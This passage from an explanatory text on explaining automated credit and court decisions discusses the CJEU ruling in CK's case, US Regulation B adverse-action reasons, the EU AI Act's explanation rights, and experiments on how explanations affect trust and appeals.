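The Court held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because people can't be expected to understand them. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse an organisation from this duty.

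The Court reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual showing how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The judgment doesn't use the terms comprehension and fidelity, but its requirements can be sorted by them:

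| What the Court required or suggested | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| A concise and intelligible explanation, not just an algorithm or a list of every step | Comprehension |
| The person can understand which of their data the organisation used | Comprehension, and fidelity if the list is to be correct |
| The procedure and principles "actually applied" | Fidelity |
| An explanation of any difference between the reported result and the real one | Fidelity |
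| Enough understanding of the reasons to respond to the decision | Ability to contest |
| How far different data would have changed the result | All three, if the statement is true and covers the data in dispute |

None of the lender's three explanations in the earlier example would clearly comply with the law. The full rule list is faithful to the model but too long to follow. The short rule is easy to follow, but its output differs from the model's on 15% of files, so it can't be the procedure applied to those applicants. The note about self-employed applicants doesn't describe a procedure. To comply, the lender would probably have to write a new explanation for each applicant, for example by stating which of their records counted against them and how.

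A counterfactual might be the easiest way to do this, since the lender can check it by running the model again. But it can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose a lender correctly reports that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's debt had been 15% lower. The applicant learns that debt mattered, but not that the model also used the minority share of the population in their neighbourhood. The Court's requirement that people understand which of their data were used should rule out this omission, at least where the neighbourhood figure counts as personal data. It is less clear how much a lender must add to a counterfactual to meet that requirement.

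The judgment also doesn't require anyone to test comprehension, so a judge can decide that an explanation is intelligible without finding out whether people like CK draw the right conclusions from it. Experiments on simulatability give some reason to doubt such a decision, because explanations that seem clear often do little to help people predict a model's outputs.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when it decides. Having a loan officer sign off each refusal may therefore make no difference to the applicant's rights if the officer nearly always follows the model.

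### Trade secrets

The most faithful explanation of a credit score might reveal the agency's formula or other people's data. Under the Court's ruling, an organisation that believes the information contains a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow a country to decide the question in advance.

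This arrangement partly solves a problem of fidelity. CK could not have known from the agency's explanation alone whether it was true, and the Court did not require the agency to give her everything on the expert's list. An authority that sees the formula can check the explanation against it for her. How well this works depends on whether the authority has staff who can make the comparison, which is much harder for a large neural network than for a points system.

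After the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to their duties on credit scoring.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

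The official interpretation of Regulation B is mostly about fidelity. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. For the Ohio application discussed earlier, a language model wrote that the borrower's income couldn't support the debt. A lender that sent this note would need evidence that income was a principal reason, even if the note sounded sensible.

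In the US, Regulation B requires a much less understandable explanation than the EU's Court of Justice does. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation's official interpretation does advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

Even accurate reasons depend on how the lender selects them. The interpretation accepts at least two methods for a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant's points compare as follows:

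| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 28 | 8 | 35 | **15** |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | **15** | 15 | 5 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method yields time in current job and payment history, and the second yields existing debt and payment history. Both notices would accurately name factors on which the applicant fell short, but an applicant who wanted to improve their chances might change jobs less often after reading the first and pay off a credit card after reading the second. With a more complex model, the lender would also have to choose an attribution technique, and those techniques often disagree. A lender with a duty to give accurate reasons therefore still has some choice about which ones the applicant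 sees.

### Who has to understand what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for people who use a system and people affected by it. These rules cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

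| Provision | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | The output, well enough to interpret it and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of relying on it too much | 2 December 2027 |
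| Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

On 2 August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 start to apply to high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety law. As of December 2026, neither article applies to any high-risk system.

Articles 13 and 14 require something closer to what Broniatowski calls interpretation than to an account of the mechanism, since a loan officer could use a score appropriately without knowing how the model calculates it. Article 14 also covers overreliance, which the experiments on decisions show is a danger. It requires developers to enable overseers to understand and override the system, but an overseer who can do both may still accept the output without reading the explanation.

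Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It reaches further than the GDPR right because it covers decisions in which a person took part, though it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also differs slightly in what must be explained, since its wording doesn't expressly require an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" inside the model. A lender might satisfy it by explaining that a model produced a risk score, that an officer reviewed the score, and that missed payments and high debt were the main reasons for refusal.

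The 2026 amendments did not change the right in Article 86, and the general start date in Article 113 is still 2 August 2026. How much protection the right gives is still unclear. It applies to decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, but the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Another amended provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. A literal reading could leave someone refused credit because of an older model without this right for years. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

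An applicant in the EU who wants an explanation of an automated refusal today would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

People who contest a decision have to argue that something about it was wrong, and knowing what a model did may not be enough for that. A feature attribution might show a refused loan applicant that their age counted heavily against them, but not whether the law allows the lender to consider age, whether the model gave it too much weight, or whether they would have repaid the loan. A court's reasons normally include a rule, which the losing party can argue is invalid or doesn't fit the facts, but an attribution contains no rule. Tests of fidelity have shown that attributions can also be wrong about which inputs mattered.

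One reply is that the applicant's lawyer can supply the legal rule. If the law forbids lenders to consider age, a faithful explanation that age affected the decision is the evidence the applicant needs. The explanation doesn't have to establish that the decision was unlawful, as long as it identifies the fact the legal argument depends on.

Counterfactuals can sometimes provide stronger evidence. If a lender changes only the applicant's sex in the file and the refusal becomes an approval, something has almost certainly gone wrong. If the refusal stands, the model may still be using other inputs related to sex. No counterfactual about the model can establish whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

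*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives a different reason for explaining decisions to people whose cases a court decides with AI. Contesting a decision can correct errors, but on some theories of justice it also has value because it treats people with dignity. Someone might then be owed an explanation even if it almost never revealed a mistake. This reason seems to make fidelity more important, because giving a person a comforting explanation that had nothing to do with the decision is not respectful.

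### Experiments with people on the receiving end

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

Both explanations made people trust the decision more. On a seven-point scale, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they had read how it reached the recommendation.

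The researchers attribute much of the effect to people feeling that the process was fair and, above all, that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for an estimated 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This estimate is based on how people's ratings varied together, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. If people mainly respond to the respect that an explanation conveys, a false or empty one might work nearly as well. In the pension experiment, people were equally satisfied with useful explanations and empty ones.

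Fewer appeals are an improvement only if the people who chose not to appeal had no good case. Someone who understands an explanation of a mistaken decision should become more likely to appeal. The experiment measured trust and intentions, not whether anyone understood how the AI had affected the result.

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, studied 1,107 riders for a large food delivery platform in China. According to the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, the riders considered a fine imposed by an AI system, and the reasons given for it differed in two ways. A reason could be local, such as that this delivery was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late, or global, such as that late deliveries generally lead to fines. It could also be factual, describing what had happened, or counterfactual, such as that the rider could have avoided the fine by taking only orders they could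 deliver on time.

Riders accepted the decision more readily when given local reasons rather than global ones, and counterfactual reasons rather than factual ones. Combining local and counterfactual reasons weakened these benefits, and the researchers attribute this to information overload. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario gave similar results.

*When AI Becomes Your Boss*, in the Journal of Management Studies, lists understanding among the things tested, but the effects it reports concern acceptance and relations with management, not how many riders could correctly explain or predict a fine. It also presents one explanation as bad and another as good for a rider whose rating has dropped. The bad one mentions a 15% increase in delays in the city centre, along with some jargon, while the good one advises the rider to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The advice is much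 easier to follow in traffic, but the 15% figure is the only part that a rider could check and dispute. A platform could send the advice immediately and make the figures available later.

Other studies of people affected by AI decisions have also focused on perceptions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that making an AI judge's decisions more interpretable narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. Pfeuffer reports an experiment with 929 people in which a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether they thought an AI system fair, trusted it and accepted its decisions. A refused applicant who complains about an explanation may therefore be partly complaining about the refusal, which is another reason not to measure understanding by satisfaction.

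Researchers could test more directly whether people can contest a decision by putting a mistake in half of the decisions, such as a missed payment that the applicant's own records disprove. A good explanation should make people more likely to appeal the mistaken decisions and less likely to appeal the sound ones. If appeals fell equally in both groups, the explanation would only be discouraging people from appealing, without helping them recognize mistakes.

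Evidence from real cases is even scarcer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI assistance affected the people whose cases it helped to assess or decide. Existing evaluations mostly recorded whether staff who used the tools said they had saved time and liked the results.
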